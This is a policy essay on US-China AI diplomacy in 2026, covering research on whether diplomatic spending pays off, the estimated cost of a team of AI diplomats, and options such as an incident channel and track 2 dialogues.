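The administration has explained several times why it is staying out of global AI rules. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In September 2026, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. He repeated the administration's objection to global regulation at the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither Kratsios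 nor Trump cited a shortage of people or money in these statements.

This administration negotiates about AI when it wants something, which suggests that it isn't hiding a lack of capacity behind a principle. It launched the Pax Silica supply chain initiative five months after the layoffs of July 2025. By mid-November 2026 it had also signed a supply chain agreement with nine countries, according to a reporter's question to Mao Ning carried by China News Service. Mao replied that countries should not form "closed and exclusive small circles" on AI.

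The United States has also made technology deals with individual allies. A September 2025 deal with Britain promised cooperation between the two countries' testing institutes, but the United States paused it three months later because of trade disputes.

Supply chain talks suit economic officials because they concern chips, minerals, investment and data centres, and companies can supply much of the expertise. This makes them easier to staff than talks about whether a model could escape its developer's control. These deals show that the United States can find negotiators for the AI subjects its leaders care about, but not that it has enough people for every kind of AI negotiation.

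### Which explanation fits?

US talks with China produced more in 2026, after the State Department's AI offices had been broken up, than in 2024, when the offices were intact. The officials of 2026 agreed on a continuing dialogue and an incident channel, which their predecessors had not done. This suggests that a lack of experts was not the main obstacle to the talks.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staffing. The offices were intact in 2024, but the Geneva delegation had little technical expertise. By 2026, models were far more capable, and both governments had seen what the models could do to computer networks. Trump and Xi also met three times between May and November, partly because their countries were hosting major summits. Those meetings gave officials deadlines that their predecessors lacked. A fully staffed government might have achieved more in the same conditions,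 but the 2026 talks show that the United States had enough diplomats to open a dialogue.

Mistrust explains the content of the talks better than their timing. It did not obviously decrease between 2024 and 2026. In the same months as the talks, the United States tightened chip controls, and the administration pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts thought the new chip rules would test the improved relationship. Trump and Xi still met three days later. Mistrust did help limit the agreements to subjects on which neither side had to reveal or give up much.

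Leaders' decisions explain the timing of the talks well. Talks began six months after Biden and Xi approved them, and resumed four months after Trump and Xi gave their approval. Trump has been willing to talk but, apart from the principle about military decisions, has shown very little willingness to accept limits. Xi's position is less clear. China often calls for global rules, but it has published no offer to restrict its own frontier models as part of a deal with Washington.

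Split authority held back the earlier talks more than the recent ones. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng each have their president's confidence and can exchange concessions across several subjects, which made it easier to include AI in a package in September. But the AI talks now depend on the rest of that package. The two countries still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide the future of their trade truce. A dispute over either could stop the AI talks, as a trade dispute stopped the cooperation with Britain.

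Turnover is a weaker explanation than it first appears. The Geneva talks had already stalled before Biden left office, and the Trump administration then waited nearly sixteen months before agreeing to new ones, much longer than the few months new officials might need to learn the subject.

### Can the dialogue last?

Those who blame a lack of capacity can reasonably answer the events of 2026 by saying that a channel is much easier to open than to keep useful. Two presidents can approve one in a single meeting, and a few aides can write the announcement, as the September text on AI is only three sentences long. Running the channel takes staff who can assess and answer an alert at any hour, and someone to prepare the next meeting while ministers are busy with tariffs. Asia Society expects even a modest set of arrangements to take one to two years.

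The Geneva talks support this reply. They lacked technical expertise, according to Asia Society, and the channel lapsed after one meeting. But many older dialogues with China ended while the State Department still had plenty of staff to attend them. A lasting dialogue needs staff, but they can't keep it going if leaders lose interest.

The Treasury could also borrow people from CAISI, the Energy Department and the National Security Agency. The delegations that negotiated nuclear limits with the Soviet Union also drew on several agencies. A temporary team might be enough to define an incident and agree on a reporting form. It would be less suitable for a channel that has to work for years, because its members would still have their old jobs and their home agencies would want them back.

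Future talks should make it easier to tell which limit matters most. If the trade truce collapses and China cancels the next session, more American experts would not have prevented the cancellation. But if both presidents stay committed and the delegations keep meeting, yet a year from now they still haven't defined a serious incident, a lack of capacity will explain that failure much better than it explains anything that has happened so far.

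## Does spending on diplomacy bring a return?

Spending on diplomacy probably brings a return, but nobody has measured its size. Countries tend to export more to places where they have an embassy. In years when an ambassador changes, American exports seem to fall and minor military confrontations seem to become more likely. But these findings are mostly about having an embassy and an ambassador at all, and the United States already has embassies almost everywhere. There is much less evidence on what a larger budget would add. The most impressive figures divide a treaty's value by its negotiators' pay, which leaves out most of the costs.

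### Embassies and exports

Most research on the effects of diplomacy is about trade, because governments publish export figures every year, while wars that diplomats prevented can't be counted. *The Foreign Service and Foreign Trade* (Rose, 2005) compared the exports of 22 large countries to about 200 destinations in 2002 and 2003. A journal published the study in 2007, and many economists have since used its approach.

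Rose started from a "gravity model", which predicts trade between two countries from their size, wealth and distance apart. After adding other influences, such as a shared language or a trade agreement, Rose checked whether countries sold more than predicted where they had more posts. In simplified form, the equation is:

ln(exports) = gravity factors + γ × number of posts

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and γ (gamma) is roughly the proportional change in exports that goes with one more post, so a γ of 0.10 means an increase of about 10 percent.

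The obvious problem is reverse causation. Governments open posts where trade is already growing, so a country may have five consulates in a market because it sells a lot there. A simple comparison would then make it look as if the consulates had produced exports that came before them.

Rose tried to get around this with "instruments", which are things that affect how many posts a country opens but should not otherwise affect its exports. Some measured a destination's importance, such as its oil reserves. Others measured how pleasant it would be to live there, such as the number of Lonely Planet guides to it and the number of its places on Condé Nast's list of top destinations. If governments open more posts in attractive places because diplomats like living there, they are not opening those extra posts because of trade, so any rise in exports that goes with them is more likely to be an effect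 of the posts.

| Method | Change in exports per extra post |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 10% |
| Separate baseline for each exporter | 8% |
| Instruments | 6% |
| Instruments, separate baseline for each exporter | 4% (could be zero) |
| Instruments, separate baseline for each destination | 169% |

Rose's summary of 6 to 10 percent leaves out the last two rows. The 169 percent estimate is not believable, probably because the instruments describe only the destination, and a model with a separate baseline for each destination already accounts for most or all of the differences they measure. The other instrument estimates are more sensible but still doubtful, because a city with good hotels and several guidebooks is likely to attract exporters as well as diplomats.

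The first post in a country, almost always the embassy, was associated with a rise in exports of at least 120 percent. Each later post added 5 to 11 percent, and the gain shrank as the number of posts grew. Rose accepted that reverse causation accounted for some of the embassy effect. A country has little reason to open an embassy in an island state, for example, if it exports nothing there.

The results for the United States alone are imprecise. One more American post was associated with 6 to 19 percent more exports, depending on the method, but two of the three estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

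The average can be badly misleading for a single post. The United States sells Japan about $80 billion of goods a year. If each post added 6 percent, closing the consulate in Nagoya, which has one American employee, would cost American companies nearly $5 billion a year in sales. Rose had to count every post equally because few countries publish how many people at each post work on exports. The estimate therefore doesn't measure what a small consulate is worth, or what more staff at an existing embassy would add.

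### Thirty-two studies together

*Does Economic Diplomacy Work?* (Moons and van Bergeijk, 2016), a meta-analysis, combined the results of 32 studies of how embassies, consulates, trade missions, state visits and similar tools affect trade and investment. Of their 963 estimates, 475 were positive and statistically significant, and the other 488 were insignificant or negative.

The studies measured diplomacy in different units, and many did not report the figures needed to convert them, so no average effect could be calculated. The analysis used statistical significance instead, which can show whether diplomacy seems to have some effect, but not whether the effect is large.

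Across the studies they reviewed, Moons and van Bergeijk found a positive effect that differed clearly between tools. Embassies did better than consulates in most of their tests, and state visits did badly. Studies in economics journals reported weaker results than working papers and studies in other fields. The studies also found little effect on trade between rich countries, which matters for the United States because many of its largest markets are rich. Moons (2018), in *25+ years of economic diplomacy research*, again found weak results for consulates, export promotion agencies, trade missions and state visits.

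If most estimates in the pooled studies include trade growth that embassies did not cause, their average will too. The studies also use overlapping methods, and Rose supplied 105 of the 627 most detailed results, although some of the calculations gave less weight to studies with many estimates.

World Bank researchers estimated in 2006 that each additional dollar for the median export promotion agency raised exports by $40. The benefit is less than $40, because the exporter has to pay for workers and materials that could have produced something else. If the exporter keeps ten cents of each dollar, the gain is $4, or less if some of those sales replaced sales to other countries. These agencies also do much narrower work than a foreign ministry. Moons and van Bergeijk caution that even a real effect on trade does not show that the spending is efficient.

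A better way to deal with reverse causation is to follow the same markets before and after an embassy opens or closes. Ferguson and Forslid (2019), in *Sizing Up the Impact of Embassies on Exports*, did this with firm-level data from Sweden and Norway. When Sweden opened an embassy, they compared the change in Swedish firms' exports with the change in Norwegian firms' exports. A boom in the host country should help both, so any extra Swedish growth more likely comes from the embassy. They found that both large and medium-sized firms responded to openings.

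This removes causes of growth that the two neighbours share, but not those that affect only one of them. If Sweden opens an embassy because a Swedish telecoms company is about to win a large contract, Norwegian firms are a poor comparison. The results also come from small countries with far fewer embassies than the United States, so a new embassy may matter more to them.

### What happens when an ambassador leaves

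The same problem is harder to solve in studies of conflict. Suppose a president recalls an ambassador because a quarrel is getting worse, and shots are fired a month later. The vacancy and the shots appear together in the data, but the quarrel caused both. A president may also keep an ambassador in place during a crisis, which would hide any harm that vacancies do.

Routine rotations help separate the effects of an ambassador's departure from the effects of events that might have prompted it. American ambassadors usually serve for about three years. When one leaves because the three years are up, the date depends mostly on when the ambassador arrived, not on that year's events.

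Malis (2021), in *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, used this schedule to study American ambassadors from 1960 to 2014. An embassy was about 25 percentage points more likely to change ambassadors three years after a new one arrived. Malis then compared countries due for a change in a given year with countries that were not, adjusting for differences such as earlier vacancies and past trade and disputes.

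A change of ambassador raised the chance of a new militarised dispute with the United States that year by 2.2 percentage points and cut American exports to the country by about 10 percent. A militarised dispute is a threat, display or use of force short of war, and can be fairly minor. In the raw data, disputes began in 1.9 percent of the years in which an embassy changed ambassadors and in 1 percent of the other years.

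The effects appeared in the year when the ambassador was due to leave, but not in the year before or after. That makes it hard to argue that officials chose the arrival dates with future trouble in mind, because they would have had to predict it exactly three years ahead.

A fishing dispute shows how an ambassador might make a difference. In 1994, talks between the United States and Canada over Pacific salmon stalled while American boats kept fishing, and Canada threatened to obstruct a shipping route to Alaska. The American ambassador, James Blanchard, persuaded the White House to cap the American catch, and the talks continued. Blanchard left in 1996, and the post stayed empty into 1997. In May 1997, with the talks stalled again, the Canadian coast guard made armed seizures of American fishing boats. An ambassador might have prevented this, but the two countries also still hadn't agreed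 on who could catch the salmon that moved between their waters.

Malis's second case is less convincing. In December 1964 Egypt shot down an American oil company's plane, and Malis connects this with a change of ambassador. But the new ambassador, Lucius Battle, had already been in Cairo for more than two months. Battle later admitted he had been unprepared for the job, which may have mattered, but the two governments were also quarrelling over food aid, Yemen and the Congo.

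This is the strongest evidence that diplomacy affects conflict, but it is based on only 86 disputes in about half a century. Given the margin of error, the effect could be anywhere from almost zero to more than four percentage points for disputes, and from 2 to 17 percent for exports.

The 10 percent fall in exports that Malis estimates is an average that gives every country the same weight, so it doesn't mean that total American exports would fall by 10 percent if every ambassador left. The United States sells more to Canada in a few days than it sells to some countries in a year. In a small market, one delayed aircraft order can greatly change the annual total.

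These results also should not be applied directly to the vacancies of 2026. Malis's separate estimate for the length of a vacancy implies that a full year without an ambassador raises the chance of a dispute by 9.5 percentage points. At that rate, ninety embassies without ambassadors would produce eight or nine additional disputes a year, but the data contain fewer than two a year in total. The typical vacancy in the study lasted about 100 days, and few people would expect the ninetieth year-long vacancy to do as much harm as a short gap at one embassy.

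These studies are also about rank, not the number of staff. When an ambassador leaves, an acting chief takes over with the same building and most of the same staff. Malis (2023), in *Status and Influence in the Foreign Policy Bureaucracy*, argues that other officials use presidential appointment and Senate confirmation to judge how seriously to take someone. If that is right, paying the acting chief more would not help.

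### Do larger embassies reach more agreements?

The closest evidence on additional staff comes from Malis and Thrall (2025), in *Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation*. They used State Department directories to track the senior officers at each embassy and matched them with more than 5,000 bilateral executive agreements that the United States signed between 1989 and 2016. In a sample of 1,393 agreements, embassy staff had signed 48 percent.

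Large embassies may sign more agreements simply because the State Department sends more people to important countries. Malis and Thrall therefore looked at the months before a president sought re-election. Presidents have less time for foreign policy then, which gives embassies more freedom, and election dates do not depend on relations with any particular country.

Embassy size mattered more during these periods. Having one standard deviation more officers, roughly the typical difference between embassies, was associated with an increase of about 18 percentage points in the rate of signing, compared with a usual rate of about 0.52 agreements per country every six months. Measures of officers' experience were associated with increases of 8 to 15 points. Officers' specialities also affected the subjects of the agreements embassies reached.

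Staff numbers and knowledge seem to affect what embassies achieve, at least when Washington is not paying close attention. But the research design provides better evidence that the effect of embassy size varies over time than of how much an additional officer achieves on average. Presidents sought re-election only four times in those years. The count also omits most embassy staff, because the directories list mainly the ambassador, the deputy, section heads and representatives of other agencies.

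The number of agreements is also a poor measure of their value. Another agreement on military supplies might save both armies some trouble, or the two governments might have managed well without it. An embassy that spent a year preventing a bad law in its host country would appear idle by this measure because it signed no agreements.

The embassies' freedom has limits too. In the late 1960s Michael Ely, an American economic officer in Algeria, negotiated a $28 million commodities agreement while Washington had no clear policy on the country. Just before the signing, a dispute over an American citizen's farm drew political attention to Algeria, and the deal never took effect.

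### Comparing a UN mission with an American one

Supporters of diplomatic spending sometimes cite a 2018 GAO report that compared the cost of a UN peacekeeping mission in the Central African Republic with that of a hypothetical, comparable American operation. The UN had budgeted $2.4 billion for the mission's first 39 months. GAO estimated that the American operation would have cost about $5.7 billion.

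The American share of the UN budget was about $700 million, an eighth of what the United States would have paid to do the job alone. Acting through the UN was cheaper because American soldiers and police cost more to pay, house and transport, and because other countries pay most of the UN's bill.

This is a good argument for sending peacekeepers through the UN if a government has already decided it wants them in the country, but a much weaker one for diplomacy in general. Most of the $2.4 billion paid for soldiers, police, vehicles and bases. Diplomats had to win votes in the Security Council and persuade countries to send troops, but GAO did not estimate the cost or effect of that work.

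The comparison also assumes that the two operations would have done the same job. GAO noted that an American force would have had advantages such as faster deployment, while the UN has wider international acceptance. Because the comparison is between two ways of sending peacekeepers, it cannot show whether the mission was worth $2.4 billion. Without the UN, the United States would probably have sent nobody, in which case the mission cost it $700 million rather than saving it $5 billion.

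### Dividing a treaty by its negotiators' salaries

People also often argue that small teams of negotiators can produce enormous benefits. One example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments finished negotiating in 1992. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The negotiators' salaries were tiny compared with almost any value one could put on destroying those weapons.

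But carrying out a disarmament treaty also costs money. The United States spent roughly $40 billion destroying its chemical weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent organisation in The Hague to carry out inspections. These costs can be well worth paying, but they belong in any estimate of the return that includes the benefits of destroying the weapons.

The treaty was also only one of the causes. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, seven years before negotiators finished the text, and the end of the Cold War made it easier for Russia to give up its weapons. Nobody knows how much of the destruction would have happened without the convention.

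The results of diplomacy can also depend on military spending, as they did in Syria. In September 2013 the American and Russian foreign ministers took three days to agree on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria then gave up about 1,300 tonnes. The talks followed an American threat of air strikes, which was believable only because the United States had already paid for the aircraft and ships. Several countries then had to transport and destroy the chemicals. The deal did not remove the whole danger, because the Syrian government used sarin again in 2017.

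Counting only successful negotiations also inflates the estimated return. Governments spent more than six years negotiating inspections for the ban on biological weapons, and the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. An estimate of what negotiation usually returns has to include the salaries paid to diplomats in failed talks as well as successful ones.

An invented example shows how much these omissions matter. Suppose a treaty brings $10 billion in benefits and its negotiators cost $10 million, an apparent return of $1,000 per dollar. Now suppose that carrying out the treaty costs $4 billion, and that half of both the benefits and these costs would have occurred anyway. The treaty is then responsible for $5 billion in benefits and $2 billion in costs. If nine similar negotiations failed, the ten together cost $100 million. That brings total costs to $2.1 billion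 and the return to about $2.40 per dollar.

The corrected example still supports paying for negotiators. After the costs of carrying out the treaty, the world is $3 billion better off, or $30 for every dollar spent on the ten negotiations. Talks cost so little that one very valuable success can justify many failures. But these numbers are made up, and the answer depends almost entirely on how often negotiations succeed and how much would have happened without them, neither of which is known. Even if the $30 figure were right, it would be an average, and wouldn't show that doubling the number of negotiators would double the number of treaties.

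### Unofficial talks as a subsidy

Some of the same arguments apply to track 2 dialogues, which have become more common in recent decades. Founders Pledge's report on these dialogues takes its idea of a "diplomatic subsidy" from research on lobbying. According to that research, lobbyists often help legislators who already agree with them instead of trying to change minds. They do some of the legislators' work, such as research and drafting, which in effect adds to the legislators' budgets.

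Unofficial dialogues could help diplomats by working out technical details and testing ideas before officials meet. They can also keep talks going when a new president has no interest in them. The government gets expertise and time without paying for them, and a charity that funds a dialogue reaches decision-makers in two countries at once.

If this is right, unofficial talks are a poor replacement for official staff. A subsidy helps someone who wants to act and has time to use it, which is another reason these talks need close links to officials.

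The evidence that such dialogues work is thin. The report draws on historical cases and interviews with organisers, participants and officials. These are good sources for learning how dialogues might work but poor ones for learning how often they do, because organisers have reasons to believe in dialogues and historians write more about the ones that led to treaties. Founders Pledge also funds such dialogues itself. The report acknowledges that it is not trying to make a definitive case and that self-promotion makes some claims of success hard to evaluate.

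Henry Kissinger's opening to China shows how hard it is to tell whether unofficial meetings caused a diplomatic result. Kissinger attended several Pugwash meetings in the 1960s and learned through contacts there that the Soviet Union feared an American approach to China. A few years later, as Nixon's national security adviser, he helped to arrange one. Founders Pledge thinks Kissinger might have had the idea without Pugwash, or that any national security adviser would have seen the opportunity.

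The report cites one estimate of the effect, by the political scientist Tobias Böhmelt. He found that official mediation of conflicts was generally more effective than unofficial mediation, and that combining the two was 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone. Founders Pledge rightly calls this weak evidence. Disputes that attract several kinds of mediators may be easier to settle, and governments that invite many mediators may already want peace.

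Some supporters also rely on psychological research finding that contact between groups reduces prejudice. Much of that research began with situations such as black and white students sharing rooms. Founders Pledge doubts that the results carry over to governments, which can have real conflicts of interest even when their diplomats like each other.

Unofficial talks can also do harm. One person told Founders Pledge that Chinese intelligence officers fill some of the seats at certain dialogues. Participants may pass on false claims about what a rival's weapons can do, or interfere with official negotiations. An estimate of the return would have to subtract these harms and include the dialogues that achieved nothing, but no list of those dialogues exists.

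A dialogue session costs so little that even a small chance of preventing a disaster could justify it. Funding some dialogues is therefore a reasonable bet, but a charity or government can't use this argument to decide whether to fund ten or twenty.

### What would the next dollar buy?

Diplomacy as a whole probably brings more benefit than it costs, since a country with no embassies would struggle to protect its citizens, learn what other governments want or settle disputes. But nobody in Congress is proposing to close every embassy, so the practical question is how much benefit the next dollar would add. That could be much less than the average benefit per dollar.

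Rose's results suggest that additional spending would bring a smaller return, at least for exports. The first post in a country brought the large gain, and the United States already has 175 embassies. More money would mostly buy another consulate or more staff at existing posts. It could also pay for guards and buildings, which might save lives but probably wouldn't increase trade or produce agreements.

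The weak evidence of a gain does not show that the spending is wasted. Suppose another officer abroad costs $500,000 a year and exporters keep ten cents of each additional dollar of sales. The officer would need to bring in $5 million of exports a year to cover the cost. In Japan, that would be less than 0.01 percent of American sales, far too little for any of these studies to detect. An officer could cover the cost many times over, or achieve nothing, without changing the published results.

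The State Department could learn more by experimenting. The next time it has money for 50 more officers, it could choose 100 embassies that could use one and draw lots to decide which 50 get one first. After three years, it could compare what the two groups achieved. Trade and agreements would be the easiest results to count, and experienced diplomats could judge the rest without knowing which embassies had received an extra officer.

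Until someone runs such an experiment, the case for a larger budget rests mainly on Malis and Thrall's evidence about embassy staff and on judgement about what particular posts lack. The case for filling ambassadorships quickly is stronger, and doing so needs very little money. It mostly requires the president to nominate people and the Senate to vote on them.

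## Would more AI diplomats make a difference?

More AI diplomats would probably help if someone with the president's backing told them what to negotiate and technical staff worked alongside them. Fifty officers abroad would cost roughly $25 million a year, which would be worth the money if they reduced the risk of an AI disaster even very slightly, but nobody knows whether they would. The case is strongest for about 20 people to run the new dialogue with China between summits, and weaker for sending generalists to many embassies.

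### What 50 officers would cost

In 1994 the State Department budgeted $228,000 for the first year of a new American position abroad, according to GAO. This covered $60,000 for salary, $93,000 for allowances and benefits, and $75,000 for other costs such as furniture and security. Consumer prices have more than doubled since then, so the same package would cost slightly over $500,000 today.

A newer official figure covers only pay, benefits and allowances. GAO's *State Department* (2024) reports that the department spent $3.1 billion on these for about 9,000 employees abroad in fiscal 2023, or about $344,000 each. This is a little too high because the total includes some housing for other agencies' staff. Adjusting for inflation and adding the 1994 allowance for furniture and security at today's prices brings the cost to about $545,000 per employee. The two methods give similar enough results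 to use $500,000 per officer, or $25 million for 50.

The cost depends on how senior the diplomats are and where they are posted. Payroll costs alone averaged $159,500 for entry-level staff abroad and $321,311 for senior staff. AI diplomats would mostly be mid-career and work in expensive cities such as London, Tokyo and Geneva. FEDweek's *Overseas Presence Scrutinized* cites a federal budget that put the full cost of an overseas employee at $491,000. The article is undated, but its description of staffing reviews suggests it was written in the mid-2000s. If so, the figure would be about $800,000 in today's dollars, and the team would cost $40 million.

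Staff in Washington would be much cheaper than staff abroad. In 1994 some agencies estimated that a person abroad cost two to three times as much as one at home. Most of the Cold War arms control staff worked in Washington and travelled to the talks, and many AI diplomats could do the same.

### How much risk they would have to remove

Suppose that misuse of AI could cause a loss of $100 billion, for example by letting attackers shut down banks, hospitals and power companies. That is slightly more than the American economy produces in a day. The team would pay for itself if the reduction in the yearly chance of this loss, multiplied by the size of the loss, equalled the team's cost:

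reduction in probability = $25 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.00025

This is 0.025 percentage points, or one chance in 4,000. If the risk without the team were 1 percent a year, the team would have to lower it to 0.975 percent.

| Size of the loss | Reduction needed if the team costs $25 million | Reduction needed if it costs $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.25 points a year | 0.4 points a year |
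| $100 billion | 0.025 points a year | 0.04 points a year |
| $1 trillion | 0.0025 points a year | 0.004 points a year |

The calculation shows that the proposal is cheap, but not that it would work. It includes only the cost and the possible loss, and leaves out what the officers would do. Any other use of $25 million would have the same break-even point, however little it reduced the risk. Spending the money on better security for hospital computers might reduce the risk by more than the officers would. The team could also increase the risk, for example by revealing a weakness to the wrong people.

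Congress would have to judge the team by smaller results, such as whether the United States and China had agreed on what counts as a serious incident. Counting disasters wouldn't work, because a team that exactly broke even would prevent one $100 billion loss every 4,000 years on average.

### What the officers could do

Diplomats can find out what other governments know and intend. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defended the US-China dialogue on these grounds in July 2026. Chu called talking "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, Chow reported. An officer in Beijing who speaks Chinese and understands model testing could learn things a visiting delegation would miss, such as which ministry has started hiring evaluators.

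Members of Congress want more of this information. Dang's *US draft bill targets Beijing’s AI rise* describes a draft House bill that would require the State Department to compare Chinese AI systems with American ones within 180 days. But much of that comparison could come from published benchmarks, and intelligence agencies and companies already follow Chinese AI closely. Chu was also defending talks rather than asking for more staff. Additional officers would be most useful for learning what Chinese officials worry about and what they might agree to.

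Officers could also build contacts before a crisis. On 18 September 2026, 29 House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Rubio and Treasury Secretary Bessent to ask for a sustained dialogue with China. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists the letter's four aims:

- shared standards and red lines for AI safety
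- a standing channel for emergencies
- measures to deal with the spread of advanced AI to third parties
- talks between American and Chinese researchers

The presidents agreed to set up an incident channel about a week later. The letter's four aims don't mention hiring diplomats, but all of them would take staff time.

A crisis line helps only if the other side answers, and China has not always done so. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, according to ChinaTalk. Karson and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the line also requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. They add that calls on an older hotline went unanswered after an American bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft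 collided in 2001.

More contacts would not have solved these problems if Beijing was staying silent to show its anger. They would help more with an accident neither government wanted, because officials who had dealt with each other before could more easily judge whether a warning was honest. They might help most with friendly governments, which have less reason to ignore a call.

Continuity is the best argument for permanent staff. The next exchange in the new dialogue is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese text, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Staff who met between summits could settle such differences, and more serious ones.

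Asia Society also expects personnel continuity to matter, because the leaders of American agencies change with each administration. Career staff could provide some of that continuity, but only if the next administration keeps their office open.

### Objections and replies

More State Department officers would have no authority to commit the government, but much of the work doesn't require it. They could, for example, regularly exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks with Chinese officials. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the dialogue take this form, with neither side trading concessions. The Treasury leads the talks with China, however, and even 50 new officers would achieve very little if Bessent never consulted them.

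Additional AI diplomats would still need permission to share information and a way to reach Bessent when a Chinese offer required a decision. That is a good reason to settle the team's mandate before hiring it.

**Most of the important knowledge is in AI companies and CAISI.** Negotiators still have to know what to ask and when a company's answer serves its own interests. Jay Kimmel, the former diplomat who wrote the ChinaTalk article, suggests asking the public for comments on the AI talks, as the government did for its new trade board with China. This would cost almost nothing and could bring in outside researchers. But a generalist might struggle to judge their replies, which is a reason to hire technical people instead of more generalists.

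More technical staff might not have helped the 2024 Geneva talks, though. Like Helen Toner, MacCarthy and Schonander think the experts were on the American side, and they add that the discussion drifted into politics and trade. If they are right, someone needed to agree with the Chinese beforehand on who should attend, which is ordinary diplomatic work.

**Talks could leak secrets or weaken competition policy.** Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May 2026 that a dialogue with China would probably involve intellectual property theft. The Democrat Andy Kim and the Republican James Lankford were more open to one. Kimmel describes a related worry that China will draw out negotiations to delay changes it dislikes. In 2015 the US and China agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking, but Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable.

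The risk of leaks grows with the number of people who know the secrets, but a narrow agenda would limit it. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude export controls and Chinese access to American models from the talks, and would not press China to restrict its open-source models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tougher export controls, thinks such controls are compatible with cooperation on AI safety. The talks have not visibly softened American policy so far. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules just before the November summit. Adding officers in London or Tokyo would carry less risk of leaks than adding talks with Beijing.

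**A few senior people may be enough.** Bessent and a small staff opened a dialogue in 2026. There may also be little for a large team to discuss with China. Kimmel asked seven former officials who had taken part in talks with China to rate 12 possible topics. They gave only two a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. Six people who had worked on unofficial talks or AI safety were more optimistic about nearly every topic. Both groups were tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the former officials had direct experience of the kind of talks they were rating.

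Even a channel with a short agenda takes more than a few people. A week has 168 hours, and after holidays, training and illness, a full-time employee covers about 35 of them. Keeping one person on duty at all times therefore takes about five employees, and keeping both a diplomat and a technical expert takes about ten. Another ten could prepare meetings, negotiate definitions and keep records. This reasoning supports a team of 20 but not one of 50.

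### Other ways to spend $25 million

The table shows one alternative to 50 officers abroad, which is to hire 40 new staff and spend the rest of the money on model testing and unofficial talks. It assumes yearly costs of $300,000 for a technical expert in Washington, $250,000 for other staff there and $500,000 for an officer abroad. These figures are rough guesses, and the government might have trouble recruiting good engineers even at $300,000 a year.

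| Use | Amount | What it could buy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff for negotiators | $3 million | 10 experts | They need negotiators who will listen |
| Permanent secretariat and incident desk | $5 million | 20 staff | China has to take part |
| AI officers at key posts | $5 million | One officer at each of 10 posts | Officers rotate every few years |
| CAISI | $10 million | Twice its 2026 funding | Companies can refuse tests |
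| Track 2 dialogues | $2 million | About 7 to 20 sessions | Governments may ignore the results |

Money is probably best spent on technical staff, because they could help in talks with any government. If the dialogue with China collapsed, they could work with Britain or Japan instead.

A secretariat would be the next priority if both presidents stay committed. Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. It would agree on definitions, share information, write procedures for warnings and review incidents. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run an incident channel with technical support from CAISI, modeled on the department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notifications with other governments. That center's director comes from the State Department and its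 deputy from the military. An AI version could take its deputy from CAISI.

Karson and Koh want the channel to carry only factual, technical information and leave arguments about blame to other forums. They also recommend regular exchanges when nothing has gone wrong, so staff stay in practice. The nuclear center is probably less busy since New START expired, so it could perhaps share a watch desk with the channel. But the Treasury would have to accept another department running part of its dialogue.

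AI officers abroad are most useful where governments are making important decisions about AI. Ten good officers in cities such as Beijing, Brussels, New Delhi and Seoul would probably achieve more than 50 spread evenly across the world. They could report on draft laws, explain American rules and tell Washington whom to call. They might be called "super intelligence officers", because a State Department cable of October 2026 extended the president's preferred term to official titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*).

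More money for CAISI would improve the test evidence behind every negotiation and would be useful even if no talks took place. But the US would still need diplomats to negotiate, and some of the center's troubles, such as losing two directors in a few months, had little to do with money.

Track 2 dialogues are the cheapest option. The one between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University has been able to explore new subjects before the two governments had settled positions on them, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). But Concordia AI, which follows Chinese AI safety work, has counted 12 such dialogues between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk. Having an official read the notes from these dialogues might be more useful than funding another one.

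### What Congress has proposed

Congress has already authorised a programme similar to the 50-officer proposal, at the same cost. *Title 22* of the U.S. Code sets up a Regional Technology Officer Program with at least 15 officers, including at least two at posts in each of the State Department's regional bureaus. It authorises up to $25 million a year from 2023 to 2027. The programme's goals include shaping international agreements on new technologies and building diplomatic capacity to deal with those technologies.

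The authorisation provides no money by itself and expires in September 2027, so the simplest step for supporters of AI diplomacy might be to renew it, fund it and reserve some of the positions for AI.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Department of State Policy Provisions Act* (2025) had a section on "realigning" the technology officer programme, but the bill did not become part of the annual defence act. Most of the House's State Department bills stalled that year, and only three bipartisan ones were included in the defence act, according to the diplomats' association AFSA (2026). The Foreign Service Journal reports that the legislation that passed expands a similar programme of regional China officers. These officers follow Chinese activity from posts in other countries, and AI officers could cover a region in the same way.

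Several newer bills concern training. The Foreign Service Modernization Act would rewrite much of the law on diplomatic careers and test a Diplomatic Reserve Corps, according to Ripon Advance's *Mast proposes measure to modernize Foreign Service* (2026). The bill's U.S. House of Representatives text also has a section on training in cyber security, technology and AI. A reserve could help with AI if it let the State Department call up former officials with technical skills during a crisis, but the government would have to manage their ties to AI companies.

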